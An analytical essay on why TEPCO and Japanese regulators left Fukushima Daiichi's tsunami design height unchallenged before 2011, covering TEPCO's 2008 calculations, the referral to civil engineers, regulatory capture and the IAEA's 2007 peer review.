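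The Headquarters had not provided a fault model, so TEPCO took the magnitude 8.3 model of the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake and moved it south to the trench off Fukushima. By December 2008 it had also begun a calculation using the models of the 869 earthquake. The table compares both calculations with TEPCO's 2009 recalculation, which still used the society's standard earthquakes, and with the tsunami of 2011. Heights are in metres above the port reference level.

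| Earthquake | Magnitude | At the shore | On the ground around the main buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sources, 2009 | 8 | 5.4 to 6.1 | not reached |
| 869 source | 8.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | not reached |
| 1896 source moved off Fukushima | 8.3 | 8.4 to 10.2 | 13.7 in the north, 15.7 in the south |
| 11 March 2011 | 9.0 | about 13.1 | 14 to 15 in many places |

These figures resolve a disagreement about which earthquake produced the run-up of more than 15 m in TEPCO's 2008 work. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2012 that TEPCO had simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake and obtained a wave of about 9 m with that run-up. But the run-up matches the calculation with the relocated 1896 source. With the 869 source, the water did not reach the ground around the main buildings. The IAEA describes two calculations with different earthquakes and different results, and TEPCO's timeline and the court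 records are consistent with this.

The Carnegie Endowment argued that TEPCO should have followed up immediately because the simulation reproduced a real historical earthquake. That argument applies to the calculation for the 869 earthquake, in which the tsunami threatened only the low ground near the shore. The 15.7 m figure was based on an earthquake that had happened elsewhere and that the Headquarters believed could also happen off Fukushima. TEPCO's managers could therefore point to scientific disagreement when they set that figure aside, but they also had the less disputed result for 869.

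Shimazaki (2017), in *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波*, an article about a predicted tsunami that planners left out, argued that TEPCO's calculated height of 15.7 m nearly matched the 2011 tsunami and showed that the government's forecast was sound. The flood levels on land were close, but the 2011 wave was 3 to 5 m higher at the shore than TEPCO had calculated. The 2011 earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, also had about eleven times the seismic moment of the magnitude 8.3 earthquake used in the calculation.

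In the calculation, the sea directly in front of units 1 to 4 stayed below the 10 m ground they stood on, so the flooding probably came from the ends of the site. In 2011 the water also came over the front, and a seawall designed only for the calculated flood might not have kept that water out. Watertight doors and a power supply on higher ground would have helped wherever the water entered.

### The referral to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers

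The civil engineers thought the plant needed a much higher design-basis tsunami. On 7 March 2008 Makoto Takao, one of their managers, told colleagues responsible for construction and equipment that it was likely to be around 12 or 13 m. Masao Yoshida, head of the nuclear asset management department, heard about this and remarked that it was considerably higher than previous figures. Takao's superior, Toshiaki Sakai, took the remark as a sign of displeasure and told Takao to brief Yoshida earlier in future.

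Sakai and Takao's group studied an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site. Yoshida's deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, later told prosecutors that he found the 15.7 m figure uncomfortable and thought protection against it would be unrealistic. He also admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for setting aside the engineers' judgement. Yoshida, who was in charge of Fukushima Daiichi during the accident, told government investigators that academics calling an earthquake possible did not make it a basis for design. He described himself as "almost an amateur" in tsunami assessment.

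At a meeting on 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided that TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the Headquarters' evaluation and would keep the existing tsunami height until the society reported. Takao testified that he had not expected this and had lost heart. His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto believed that the society would confirm the danger, since nobody had technical evidence against the evaluation, and that the work would go ahead after a delay. Sakai regarded the referral as a way to gain time.

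These recollections come from people who, by the time they testified, had reason to show that they had seen the danger. But the court file includes an internal document from 7 March 2008 and an email from July 2009, and Yamashita's admission went against his own side's interests. Okuyama accepted that managers may overrule specialists after weighing other considerations, but said they must first understand the technical judgement. He found no sign that TEPCO's managers had. TEPCO has continued to argue in court that its precautions were appropriate given what was known at the time.

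According to the IAEA, TEPCO gave several reasons for waiting. It said that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, and that the society's method was the accepted standard. It also said that neither the Central Disaster Management Council nor the prefectures had planned for an earthquake there, that scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible along the trench, and that the 869 tsunami needed more research.

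The need for more research on the 869 tsunami was a valid reason. The point about magnitude 9 was irrelevant, because a magnitude 8.3 earthquake had been enough to flood the area around the reactor buildings. The society, the council and the prefectures agreed, but all had relied mainly on the same historical record, so their agreement was not an independent answer to the Headquarters, which had challenged the use of that record.

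Asking the society for its opinion had a further drawback, because the society itself had drawn up the standard list of earthquakes whose adequacy was in question. A specialist body may well correct its own work, as Kaneto expected, but the utilities used its standard, and TEPCO had asked the question and was waiting for the answer. TEPCO's timeline places this request in 2008, while the IAEA dates the utilities' request to 2009. The timeline also records a later request about the Jogan tsunami, which may explain the difference. The timeline lists the matter as still under consideration when the earthquake struck.

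The wait also held up work inside TEPCO. On 1 July 2009 Kaneto proposed a body in which different departments would plan tsunami protection together. His group knew about seawalls and breakwaters but little about reactors, so it needed other engineers to work out what a flood would do to the equipment. Sakai told him he should have won over most of the departments before the meeting. Later that month Sakai raised the subject with the manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment, who asked whether busy manufacturers could be expected to work on a problem with no fixed water level.

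Sakai agreed that they could not. His group had no authority to set the level because Muto had referred it to the society, and other groups would not design protection without one. A seawall did need a set level, since its height depends on the expected wave, but watertight doors and spare power supplies depended less on one because engineers could have designed them for a range of flood levels. Okuyama reports that TEPCO did not adopt Kaneto's proposal. In August 2010, two years after the referral, the company formed a Tsunami Measures Working Group.

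### What NISA learned in 2009 and 2011

In June 2009, during the back-check, a participant in a joint working group raised the Jogan earthquake in response to TEPCO's interim report. The following month, NISA evaluated the report and called for appropriate responses based on the results of research into the Jogan tsunami. TEPCO's timeline records these events only briefly, without naming the participant or describing the discussion, but it is good evidence that the Jogan tsunami had come up in NISA's own review nearly two years before the accident. TEPCO explained the Jogan tsunami to NISA in August and September 2009.

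NISA left the timing of any protection open, and TEPCO responded with more research, surveying tsunami sediment along the coast from November 2009 to March 2010. It drilled five boreholes near its two Fukushima plants. The two to the north contained tsunami deposits, one at a depth of half a metre and the other between 3 and 4 m, while the three to the south contained none.

TEPCO considered the results inconsistent with the model by Satake and colleagues and proposed further investigation. In January 2011 it submitted a paper on the survey to the Japan Geoscience Union. The lack of sand on the southern coast is only weak evidence against a large tsunami there, and the deposits in the north were harder to dismiss. Water can cross land without leaving a layer that survives for more than a thousand years, and three boreholes cover a very small area.

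Meanwhile the Headquarters was preparing a second edition of its long-term evaluation, due in spring 2011, that would include the sediment research. A NISA examiner warned TEPCO that the agency might issue instructions to operators, depending on what the Headquarters published. Takao emailed this warning to Muto on 22 February, and four days later Muto asked him to keep in close contact with NISA.

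At a meeting on 3 March, officials from the education ministry, which ran the Headquarters' secretariat, showed engineers from TEPCO and other utilities a draft stating that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast from central Miyagi to central Fukushima. TEPCO asked them to change the wording because it suggested that earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. The draft of 8 March included a new sentence stating that there were not enough data to tell whether they had.

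Okuyama considers this interference in a scientific document by a company with an interest in the result. The Investigation Committee was more lenient. It accepted the ministry's explanation that officials were willing to clarify misleading phrases without altering the findings, and it concluded that the published edition did not reflect TEPCO's request. Both accounts can be true, because the Headquarters rewrote the text after the March earthquake and published it in November 2011. The published edition described the 869 earthquake as the same type as the one in March, recurring about every 600 years. The absence of TEPCO's requested changes from that edition is therefore weak evidence of what the Headquarters would have published in the spring.

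TEPCO reported its 2008 results to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Yuri Kageyama of the Associated Press reported in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (2012) that regulators and utility officials had discussed a worst-case scenario at the meeting and that a review of the danger was planned. Nothing NISA ordered at that meeting could have changed the plant in time, so the delay that mattered was the almost three years in which TEPCO had the calculation and NISA did not.

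### Unknown, disputed and deferred

No one had forecast the earthquake of 11 March itself. The Investigation Committee found that many seismologists did not expect a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench because they accepted a theory that earthquakes of that size occur where the sinking plate is young and relatively light, as off Chile and Alaska. Many also believed that earthquakes repeat past patterns. Some researchers have since described the 2011 earthquake as a combination of the 1896 type, near the trench, and the 869 type, closer to land. Scientists had studied the two types separately, and nobody had envisaged them happening together.

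The IAEA argued that an assessor could have assumed a magnitude above 9 because such earthquakes had struck elsewhere around the Pacific, in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. That would have been a cautious rule for choosing a design basis, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the seismologists, whose theory gave them a reason to think the Japan Trench was different. The theory turned out to be wrong, but an operator relying on it in 2008 was not ignoring the science.

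Scientists knew of the two smaller earthquakes that TEPCO simulated, but they disputed whether a tsunami earthquake was possible off Fukushima and how far south the source of the 869 earthquake extended. The society's study could reasonably have addressed both questions. The consequences of either earthquake were harder to dispute, because TEPCO had calculated them with the method it already used for the plant.

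Even the lower of the two results would have meant a grave emergency. With the 869 source, water at the seawater pumps would have stood almost 5 m above the ground, and at least 2.6 m above TEPCO's 2009 estimate. The plant would probably have lost its normal route for removing heat to the sea and most of its diesel generators. The main buildings would have stayed dry, so the air-cooled generators, switchgear and batteries might have survived. The evidence for this lower result did not depend on the Headquarters' disputed claim.

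TEPCO put off acting on either result. The IAEA found that the company took no interim measures against the higher water levels while it waited for further studies. TEPCO could have protected some of the equipment before settling the design basis, and it already had experience of such work from making buildings watertight at Fukushima Daini.

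## Why the Japanese regulators did not challenge the operator's figure

NISA had reason to examine the tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi from 2002, when TEPCO's estimate rose above the level of the ground under the seawater pumps. It did not, and the Carnegie Endowment also criticised it for not encouraging the development of suitable computer models. Little in the Japanese rules obliged NISA to do either. Investigators disagree about why the rules were so weak and why officials did not do more on their own initiative.

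### What the rules required

Since 1970 the state had judged reactor designs against a general guide, which the NSC revised in 1990. The NSC told applicants in the revised version to consider the effect of tsunamis, and suggested computer simulation as one way of setting the design height. The IAEA noted that the guide set no standard that the result had to meet. A reviewer could ask whether an applicant had considered tsunamis, but had no official basis for saying that 3 m was too low.

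The Japan Society of Civil Engineers supplied a method in 2002, but such private standards ranked below laws, ministerial ordinances and official guides. Even the 2006 guide contained no criteria that NISA could have used to reject TEPCO's figure.

TEPCO also had no duty to keep a full account of the plant's safety up to date, although IAEA standards recommend doing so. Its permit had no expiry date. The company could raise its working figure from 3.1 to 5.7 m without changing a licensing document, so NISA never had to approve or reject the new figure.

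A review of each plant every ten years might have given the regulators an opportunity to challenge the operator's figure. Operators began these reviews voluntarily in 1992 and sent the results to the ministry, whose officials examined them and reported to the NSC. In 2003 the ministry made the reviews compulsory but reclassified them as self-assessments, and operators no longer had to submit the results. NISA's inspectors checked only that operators had carried out the reviews properly.

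The reviews did not cover the plant's design or reassess external hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis, although the IAEA's guidance recommended both. Japan explained the omission in its 2010 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members review one another's arrangements. It wrote that Japanese plants had more than the necessary safety margin, so "back-fitting", which means applying current requirements to existing plants, "has not been institutionalized".

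The authorities were equally confident about severe accidents, in which a reactor's fuel is damaged or melts. In May 1992 the NSC recommended that operators prepare to manage such accidents, and two months later the ministry asked them to do so, but neither made the measures compulsory. The NSC believed that existing regulation was sufficient and that severe accidents "could not occur from an engineering viewpoint". Between 1994 and 2002 TEPCO prepared some measures, including systems for venting the reactor containment.

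The NSC based this judgement on probabilistic safety assessments, in which analysts estimate how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor core. The results for Japanese reactors were comparable to those for reactors abroad. But the analysts had considered only equipment failures and human errors inside the plant. If the total frequency of core damage is

F = F(internal events) + F(external events),

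the NSC had an estimate of the first term and treated it as the whole. In 2010, after a discussion in the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' association, the industry again kept external events out of its safety assessments because the estimates were much less certain. Omitting an uncertain risk has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero.

### The finding of regulatory capture

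The National Diet's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC, 2012) blamed the relationship between the regulators and the industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. beSpacific's *Report*, a blog post reproducing part of the commission's summary, quotes its stronger charge of "collusion" between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

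The clearest example concerns station blackouts. In the early 1990s the NSC considered whether its design guide should require better protection against a long loss of power. It gave a large part in the work to the operators, who would have had to pay for a stricter rule. TEPCO and Kansai Electric Power objected that writing blackouts into the guide would be going too far. In its 1993 report, the NSC's working group acknowledged that a blackout of many hours could damage the core, but concluded that plants were sufficiently protected, citing the reliability of Japan's power supplies. The NSC left the guide unchanged until the accident.

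The commission also said that NISA avoided giving TEPCO clear written requirements. Scientific American quotes its finding that regulators and operators knew plants needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines, but that the regulators left the work to the operators' discretion. This criticism is more about strengthening plants against earthquakes than about tsunami height. It is also weakened by NISA's lack of a legal basis for ordering such an upgrade. The blackout guide and the 2003 change to the ten-yearly reviews are better evidence of deference, since the NSC and the ministry controlled those rules.

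NISA could be severe with TEPCO. In 2002 it disclosed 29 cases of falsified inspection records at TEPCO's three nuclear plants, and all of the company's reactors shut down for inspection. The ministry also suspended the licence of unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi for a year because employees had falsified containment leak tests. These acts broke existing rules, whereas TEPCO's tsunami height did not. A regulator can punish such breaches and still let the industry influence the rules, so the episode does not refute the charge of capture. It does make "collusion" too broad a description, especially as TEPCO kept its 15.7 m calculation from NISA for almost three years.

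### Expertise and divided authority

NISA's staff were poorly placed to dispute a technical calculation. Its policy officials joined the ministry from university, often knew little about nuclear safety and left NISA after a few years. Its technical experts came mainly from industry and stayed within the agency, but a government rule made them change jobs every two or three years. The IAEA judged this too short a time to master the work, and the parliamentary commission found that NISA depended on the operators' expertise. The agency's budget for 2010 was 12% lower than the year before.

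Recruiting from industry does not necessarily make a regulator lenient, and few other employers would have trained people to understand a reactor. But reactor engineers are not tsunami specialists. Seismologists and geologists knew most about the danger at Fukushima, and NISA had access to some of them. When the 869 earthquake came up in NISA's own working group in 2009, the agency failed to insist on an answer from the operator.

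The Carnegie Endowment partly blamed professional separation, which made nuclear officials unwilling to take advice from other fields, and an industry so concerned with earthquakes that it neglected other hazards. In a 1993 application to change the plant's permit, for example, TEPCO judged that magnitude 8 earthquakes in the Japan Trench would have little effect on the plant because they were too far away. This was reasonable for shaking, which weakens with distance, but a tsunami can cross an ocean, as did the one used to set the plant's licensed tsunami height.

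Authority, like expertise, was divided among NISA, the NSC, JNES and several ministries. The parliamentary commission called the laws a patchwork. The IAEA was more cautious, writing only that the complexity "appear[s] to have hampered" effective regulation. Its caution is justified for the tsunami height, because NISA had the unfinished back-check and the authority to ask TEPCO about it.

### The fear of admitting a danger

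Another explanation is that ordering a higher seawall would have let opponents of the plant argue that it had been unsafe and that the state was wrong to license it. International Business Times reported the parliamentary commission's conclusion that TEPCO had put off critical work at Fukushima because the work would interrupt operations and weaken the company's position in possible lawsuits. The commission also found that NISA withheld records and results of safety evaluations partly to protect itself from litigation.

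TEPCO later confirmed part of this. After the accident it wrote that it had feared that if it announced a tsunami might exceed its assumptions, the public would demand complete protection and it would have to stop operating until the work was finished. TEPCO needed to show that it was reforming when it wrote this, so it had some reason to be candid. Even so, the statement is more persuasive than general remarks about litigation, because it deals specifically with tsunamis and admits a motive that reflects badly on the company.

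Officials had the same worry about public opinion. After the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Niigata prefecture considered an emergency drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear accident. NISA replied that such a combination was extremely unlikely. Other government bodies warned that the drill could give the public "the mistaken view that major natural disasters are likely to initiate a nuclear emergency". The prefecture instead held a drill that combined a nuclear emergency with heavy snow.

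The drill shows that officials avoided suggesting a natural disaster could cause a nuclear accident, but it is only indirect evidence about seawalls. No comparable record shows a NISA official declining to question TEPCO's tsunami height for fear of litigation. There is stronger evidence that this fear led TEPCO to delay than that it led NISA to do so.

### The IAEA's "basic assumption"

The IAEA's experts on human and organisational factors looked for the cause in basic assumptions, which people rarely examine but which influence their decisions. They started from the agency's method for assessing safety culture, which treats these assumptions as underlying people's visible behaviour and shared values. The agency normally uses the method for operators and their dealings with regulators, but the experts extended it to a wider network that included the government and the public.

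The experts collected about 4,900 facts from documents, expert meetings and Japanese specialists. They sorted the facts into 26 categories and by period: before, during and after the accident. They looked for recurring themes in selected categories, mapped how the themes were connected and discussed which theme best accounted for the rest.

They concluded that the operator, the regulators, the government and the public had all come to assume that the plants' robust design and existing measures would protect them against postulated risks. Postulated risks are only those that someone has already identified, so engineers can protect a plant against all of them without asking whether any are missing.

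The experts also described how these groups reinforced one another's assumption. TEPCO and the government assured the public that nuclear power was safe. NISA then hesitated to tighten its rules because people might conclude that the plants had been unsafe. Without stricter rules, TEPCO and the public had another reason to believe that the plants were safe. Each group could take confidence from the others without anyone having checked the tsunami height. On this account, officials could have left the figure alone without being corrupt or incompetent.

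The best evidence of what officials assumed is what they wrote before 2011, because investigators cannot infer an assumption from a failure to act and then use it to explain the same failure. This evidence includes the NSC's 1992 statement on severe accidents and the government's 2010 explanation of why it did not require backfitting. NISA also opposed an NSC working group's proposal for immediate evacuation within 5 km of a plant in a serious accident, on the ground that a large release of radioactive material was extremely unlikely in Japan. These statements show that official confidence was real and affected decisions.

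Other parts of the IAEA's analysis are weaker. Its experts warned that people who know how an event ended tend to see it as more predictable than it was, and they acknowledged that NISA had been trying to improve. But they drew heavily on earlier inquiries, including the four major Japanese investigations compared in *Lessons From Fukushima*. These were carried out by the cabinet, the Diet, TEPCO, and a private group under the former newspaper editor Yoichi Funabashi. The experts' agreement with the Diet's commission about NISA's weaknesses is therefore only partly independent.

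They also concluded that the organisations could not have imagined the accident, by which they meant an earthquake, a flood, a long blackout and several reactors failing together. They classified the height of a tsunami as a known uncertainty. Their conclusion may explain why TEPCO had no plan for such a combination, but checking a height that TEPCO had already raised twice required little imagination. TEPCO also could not have worried about announcing a larger tsunami if nobody there could imagine one. The assumption is more convincing as a reason for giving the warnings little weight than for being unable to understand them.

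### The approval of unit 1 in February 2011

On 7 February 2011, a month before the accident, NISA approved another ten years of operation for unit 1, the plant's oldest reactor. Under a ministerial ordinance, operators had to assess the effects of ageing when a unit reached 30 years and every ten years after that. TEPCO checked whether selected components still worked, reviewed their inspection and repair, and drew up a maintenance programme for the next decade. It submitted the results on 25 March 2010. Before giving its approval, NISA examined them with JNES and held meetings to hear outside experts.

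This review did not consider the expected tsunami height, so a seawater pump in good condition would pass even if a tsunami was likely to submerge it. NISA allowed the reactor to continue operating for ten years even though its own work was raising doubts about the tsunami height. The back-check and NISA's request about the 869 tsunami were both still open.

The IAEA's criticism that NISA thought in compartments fits the episode better than a shortage of expertise or divided authority between agencies. The ordinance also helps explain it, because an official could review the application conscientiously without opening the file on tsunamis. A shortage of expertise is a weak explanation because NISA and its advisers spent more than ten months on the application and had specialists to judge how components age. Divided authority does not explain the episode because NISA was responsible for both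 procedures.

The approval is little evidence that NISA was captured, because an honest application of the ordinance would also have led to approval. There is also no direct evidence that officials kept tsunamis out of the review to avoid reopening the licence. The government did give a written reason for excluding design from periodic reviews, claiming in 2010 that plants already had sufficient margin. The basic assumption described by the IAEA is therefore the explanation with the best documentary support here. That assumption may still not have been innocent, because it spared the industry expensive work.

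### Culture and individual decisions

In an introductory note, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, attributed the regulatory failings more broadly to "cultural characteristics" specific to Japan. Scientific American called the passage curiously abstract. One objection is that this explanation excuses people who made identifiable decisions. If national culture caused the accident, no particular person was responsible for asking for TEPCO's calculations, and it is unclear which rule a reformer should change.

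National culture also cannot by itself explain why officials did nothing, because other Japanese people who shared it decided differently. Tohoku Electric built Onagawa on much higher ground, and the operator of Tokai-2 built a wall after recalculating the plant's tsunami height. TEPCO's own engineers pressed for protection, and members of a government disaster panel objected to planning only for earthquakes that had already happened.

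The IAEA's experts avoided this explanation. They insisted that their concepts applied to every society, and warned against "distancing through differencing", or dismissing an accident because it happened to people unlike oneself. Their own account can still be criticized for spreading responsibility too widely. The volume's editors stated at the outset that it was not meant to assign responsibility for anyone's acts or omissions. The experts also counted the public among the groups that sustained the assumption, but most residents could hardly have challenged the regulators about a risk they had not heard of. Fewer than 10% of residents in the area told the parliamentary commission that anyone had informed them that a nuclear accident was possible.

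Organisational explanations are more useful because they point to decisions that officials could have made differently. The NSC chose in 1993 to leave blackouts out of its design guide, the ministry chose in 2003 to let operators keep their ten-yearly reviews to themselves, and NISA officials chose in 2009 to ask for a response on the 869 tsunami without setting a deadline. They could have decided otherwise without foreseeing a magnitude 9 earthquake, and NISA could have asked TEPCO for its latest calculations under its existing legal powers.

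## What IAEA peer-review missions examined in Japan before 2011

Foreign experts also had chances to ask about the tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi. In June 2007 a team of senior regulators spent six days reviewing NISA. Less than a month later an earthquake exceeded the design basis of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and the IAEA sent specialists there in August 2007 and January 2008.

The reviewers said nothing about tsunamis partly because the subject was outside the scope the IAEA and Japan had agreed on. But they also noticed weaknesses that would matter in 2011 and treated them as minor, and they accepted some of their hosts' assurances without testing them, although they could have.

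### How the review of NISA worked

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), the IAEA's peer review of national regulators, was new in 2007. The agency had merged four older services into it and had carried out the first full mission in France the year before. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) gives the schedule of the Japanese visit almost hour by hour.

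Japan's government requested the review and set its scope as the safety of nuclear power plants, excluding radiation protection. NISA also asked the reviewers to look at its public information work. NISA then assessed itself by answering a questionnaire drawn from two IAEA standards. GS-R-1 covers the laws and public bodies that a state needs for nuclear safety, and GS-R-3 covers how organisations in the field manage their work.

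Three outside experts and two IAEA staff visited Tokyo from 5 to 8 February 2007 to check the self-assessment and choose topics for discussion. They chose twelve topics, including NISA's staffing, ageing plants, human factors and the licensing of new plants, and gave NISA a list of presentations to prepare.

The main team worked in Tokyo from 25 to 30 June. Its ten experts came from nine countries, and most worked for their national regulators. André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator, led them, with Jukka Laaksonen of the Finnish regulator as his deputy. From Monday to Wednesday they discussed the twelve topics with Japanese officials in two parallel groups. On Thursday four of them visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa while others interviewed the NSC, JNES, the ministry's energy agency and two industry bodies. The team gave NISA a draft by midday on Friday, and NISA had the afternoon to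 comment. The final version came out on 20 December.

The team listed 17 "good practices", 10 "recommendations" and 18 "suggestions", and introduced each with one or more paragraphs quoted from a standard. This format made it hard to report a weakness that no paragraph in the chosen standards covered.

NISA did not have to act on any of the missions' findings. The IAEA described its peer-review service as mutual learning that accepts different national approaches, not as an inspection or audit. It also hoped the reviews would harmonise regulation across its member states. These terms make it easier for a government to invite reviewers, but they give the reviewers little reason to test what their hosts tell them.

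### What lay outside the scope

The words "tsunami" and "flood" do not occur in the IRRS report or its appendices. One appendix lists the eight IAEA documents that the team assessed Japan against: the two standards, five guides on how to apply them, and the agency's statement of fundamental safety principles. None is a standard on evaluating sites or natural hazards, although the IAEA had requirements for operators to assess the tsunami danger at their sites.

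Another appendix lists the main material the Japanese side supplied. Its fourteen items include presentations, laws, the self-assessment and NISA's management policy, but no hazard assessment for any plant. The reviewers could learn from this material how NISA was supposed to work, but not that TEPCO had raised its tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi from 3.1 to 5.7 m without changing the licence.

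The preparatory team did hear about the NSC's revised seismic guide, issued five months earlier, which was the first version to mention tsunamis explicitly. Japanese officials presented it on 6 February in a 90-minute talk that also covered the licensing process, accident management and the clogging of screens that protect emergency pumps. The team then asked NISA to explain in June how it required or encouraged safety improvements at existing plants, and cited the revised guide as a case where earlier safety margins might have been too small.

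This was the right question to ask about Fukushima Daiichi, because NISA could ask for a reassessment but could not order an upgrade. Whatever NISA answered, the team made no finding on the issue. In its chapters on NISA's work, the team mentioned the new seismic guide only as an example of a regulatory decision based partly on risk estimates.

The review's scope does not fully explain this omission. Under GS-R-1, one of the two standards the team was applying, a regulator must have the authority to amend licences, enforce its requirements and make operators reassess their plants. The team quoted that paragraph in full, but its accompanying advice concerned only the division of work between NISA and the NSC and the legal wording of NISA's independence. The team could have reported the lack of power over existing plants without examining any tsunami calculations.

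The IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs), which review individual plants, were no better suited to finding the error. They examine how staff run a plant, including training, maintenance and operating procedures. They do not review the plant's design, and they take the site and the design-basis tsunami as given, so staff could do everything an OSART asked even if the plant's tsunami estimate was far too low.

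### Weaknesses that the team treated as minor

In its chapter on licensing, the IAEA team wrote that Japan had no legal rules on events beyond the design basis because its plants "are considered to be adequately safe" as a result of their preventive measures. NISA had strongly urged operators to prepare for severe accidents and estimate their risks, but both remained voluntary. Four years later, the operators at Fukushima Daiichi had no written procedure for the blackout they faced.

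In its eighth suggestion, the team said NISA should "continue to develop" a systematic approach to accidents beyond the design basis. The word "continue" implied that NISA was already on the right path. The team based the suggestion on two general paragraphs of GS-R-1, which required a regulator to match its controls to the size of the hazard but did not mention such accidents. A reviewer who wanted to call Japan's position a failure would have had little support in the standards.

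The team found that NISA and the operators had usually taken no countermeasures after events at foreign plants, or after Japanese events that had attracted little public attention. They seemed to have trouble seeing why a foreign event was relevant until something similar happened in Japan. The team cited breaks in the pipes that feed water to the reactor and a case of clogged pump screens, where prompt work began only after the problem had appeared in Japanese plants.

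Part of the trouble was that the industry and the regulators kept separate collections of reports. NISA and JNES could not see the information that the industry's institute received from its American counterpart and the World Association of Nuclear Operators. JNES received reports from the IAEA's incident system and passed compilations of them to the industry on CD-ROM, but the team said this arrangement had not worked properly.

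The fifth recommendation was that NISA should use inspection and enforcement to ensure that operators had efficient processes for learning from other plants, including foreign ones. It addressed a tendency to rely on local experience, which also shaped the tsunami estimates. Officials gave weight to equipment failures that had already happened in Japan, and engineers using the 2002 method assigned each part of the Japan Trench the largest earthquake already known there. But NISA could have checked the operators' learning processes without anyone rethinking those earthquake assumptions, because the recommendation was about incidents at nuclear plants and the strongest evidence against the assumptions came from seismologists and geologists.

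The team also named a few issues that NISA should address first. The table shows these alongside the findings most relevant to the 2011 accident.

| What the team advised | Form | Among the priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the roles of NISA and the NSC, especially in writing guides | Recommendation | Yes |
| Produce a plan for NISA's future staffing | Recommendation | Yes |
| Keep relations with industry frank, open and formal | Suggestion | Yes |
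| Ensure that operators learn from events elsewhere | Recommendation | No |
| Develop the approach to accidents beyond the design basis | Suggestion | No |
| Have operators report the conclusions of their ten-yearly reviews | Suggestion | No |
| Follow IAEA standards on keeping an overall safety report up to date | Suggestion | No |

The list of priorities included a suggestion about relations with industry but not a recommendation about foreign events, so the urgency of the advice did not depend on whether it was a recommendation or a suggestion. The other two priorities were human and organisational factors and NISA's management system.

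These choices were reasonable in June 2007. A fatal accident at the fuel company JCO in 1999 and repeated falsification of records by utilities had shown that people and organisations could fail, and the team was reviewing an organisation. The team thought NISA, the NSC and JNES had concentrated on hardware and needed to pay more attention to how people worked. In giving this advice, it assumed that the Japanese had the technical side under control. But the most dangerous error at Fukushima Daiichi was technical, in a figure that nobody at NISA had examined.

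Two of the low-ranked suggestions could have alerted NISA to that figure. An up-to-date safety report for each plant would have had to give TEPCO's current tsunami height, and a summary of each ten-yearly review would have shown officials that the reviews did not cover external hazards. Neither document would have given them a reason to doubt the list of earthquakes behind the figure, but either would have made it harder to leave 3.1 m in the licence while TEPCO used another number.

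### Assurances that the team accepted

GS-R-1 requires a regulator to be effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear technology. NISA shared a ministry with the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, but the IAEA team judged it "effectively independent" of that agency. The team suggested only that the law could reflect this more clearly in future.

The team's published reasons were legal and formal. The law required the minister to put safety ahead of promotion if the two conflicted, and the ministry had based its strategic plan on that priority. In February the preparatory team had asked for specific examples of NISA's dealings with the ministry and the energy agency, and in June the team's leader interviewed the energy agency. The report does not describe a case in which safety and promotion had conflicted and the ministry had put safety first.

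The team's own description of the staff gave reason to doubt NISA's independence. NISA's policy officials rotated through the ministry's other departments, and an official who expects to return to a department that promotes nuclear energy has a reason to avoid quarrels with it. The team discussed this rotation as a loss of expertise and suggested different rotation patterns, but did not connect it with independence. It also assessed only whether NISA was independent from the energy agency, although it had written that the whole ministry promoted nuclear energy.

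The reviewers had the impression that NISA tended to direct and overrule operators without listening to them, and they advised it to build more trust. This fits poorly with the later charge that NISA was captive to the industry. The reviewers may have seen a different part of the same relationship, since an agency can be domineering about inspections and paperwork while leaving operators to decide how high a tsunami might be. Their impression also came from a few days of meetings, some of them with industry representatives.

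In its chapter on regulations and guides, the team described four levels of rules, from the basic law on atomic energy down to standards written by academic societies. It concluded that the rules were systematic and covered "all aspects of the safety for nuclear power plants". This contradicted the chapter on licensing, where the team recorded that no legal rules covered events beyond the design basis. The same two experts appear to have been responsible for both chapters.

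The team also described how NISA endorsed the societies' standards after examining their technical basis and consulting the public. The four societies it named as examples did not include the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method every nuclear utility used to set its tsunami height. If a reviewer had asked which standard governed flooding from the sea, the answer would have led to that method, and the reviewer might then have asked who at NISA had checked the results.

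Reviewers were similarly generous about the ten-yearly reviews, writing that all important safety elements regularly received due attention from both the operator and NISA. Yet the ten-yearly reviews left out design and external hazards, contrary to the IAEA's guidance. That guidance was not among the eight documents the team had brought, so the team made its claim about "all" elements without that standard to check it against. The team recorded that most plants had estimated their accident risk "at some scope", but did not say which hazards the estimates omitted.

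The visiting reviewers had difficulty examining licensing in depth. In February the preparatory team had the impression that Japanese officials reviewed more information before granting a licence than American officials did. To confirm this, it asked to see a complete set of documents from a recent licence, in the original language. In June officials showed the team a large set and explained it. This could establish that the review was extensive, but it could hardly show outsiders whether the figures in the file were right, and it gave no information about plants licensed forty years earlier.

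The team also wrote that a large earthquake in 1995 had led to better safety standards, which in turn led to safety measures at nuclear plants. If the team meant the 2006 seismic guide, most of those measures had not yet been taken. TEPCO's first interim report on Fukushima Daiichi under that guide came nine months later and did not cover tsunamis.

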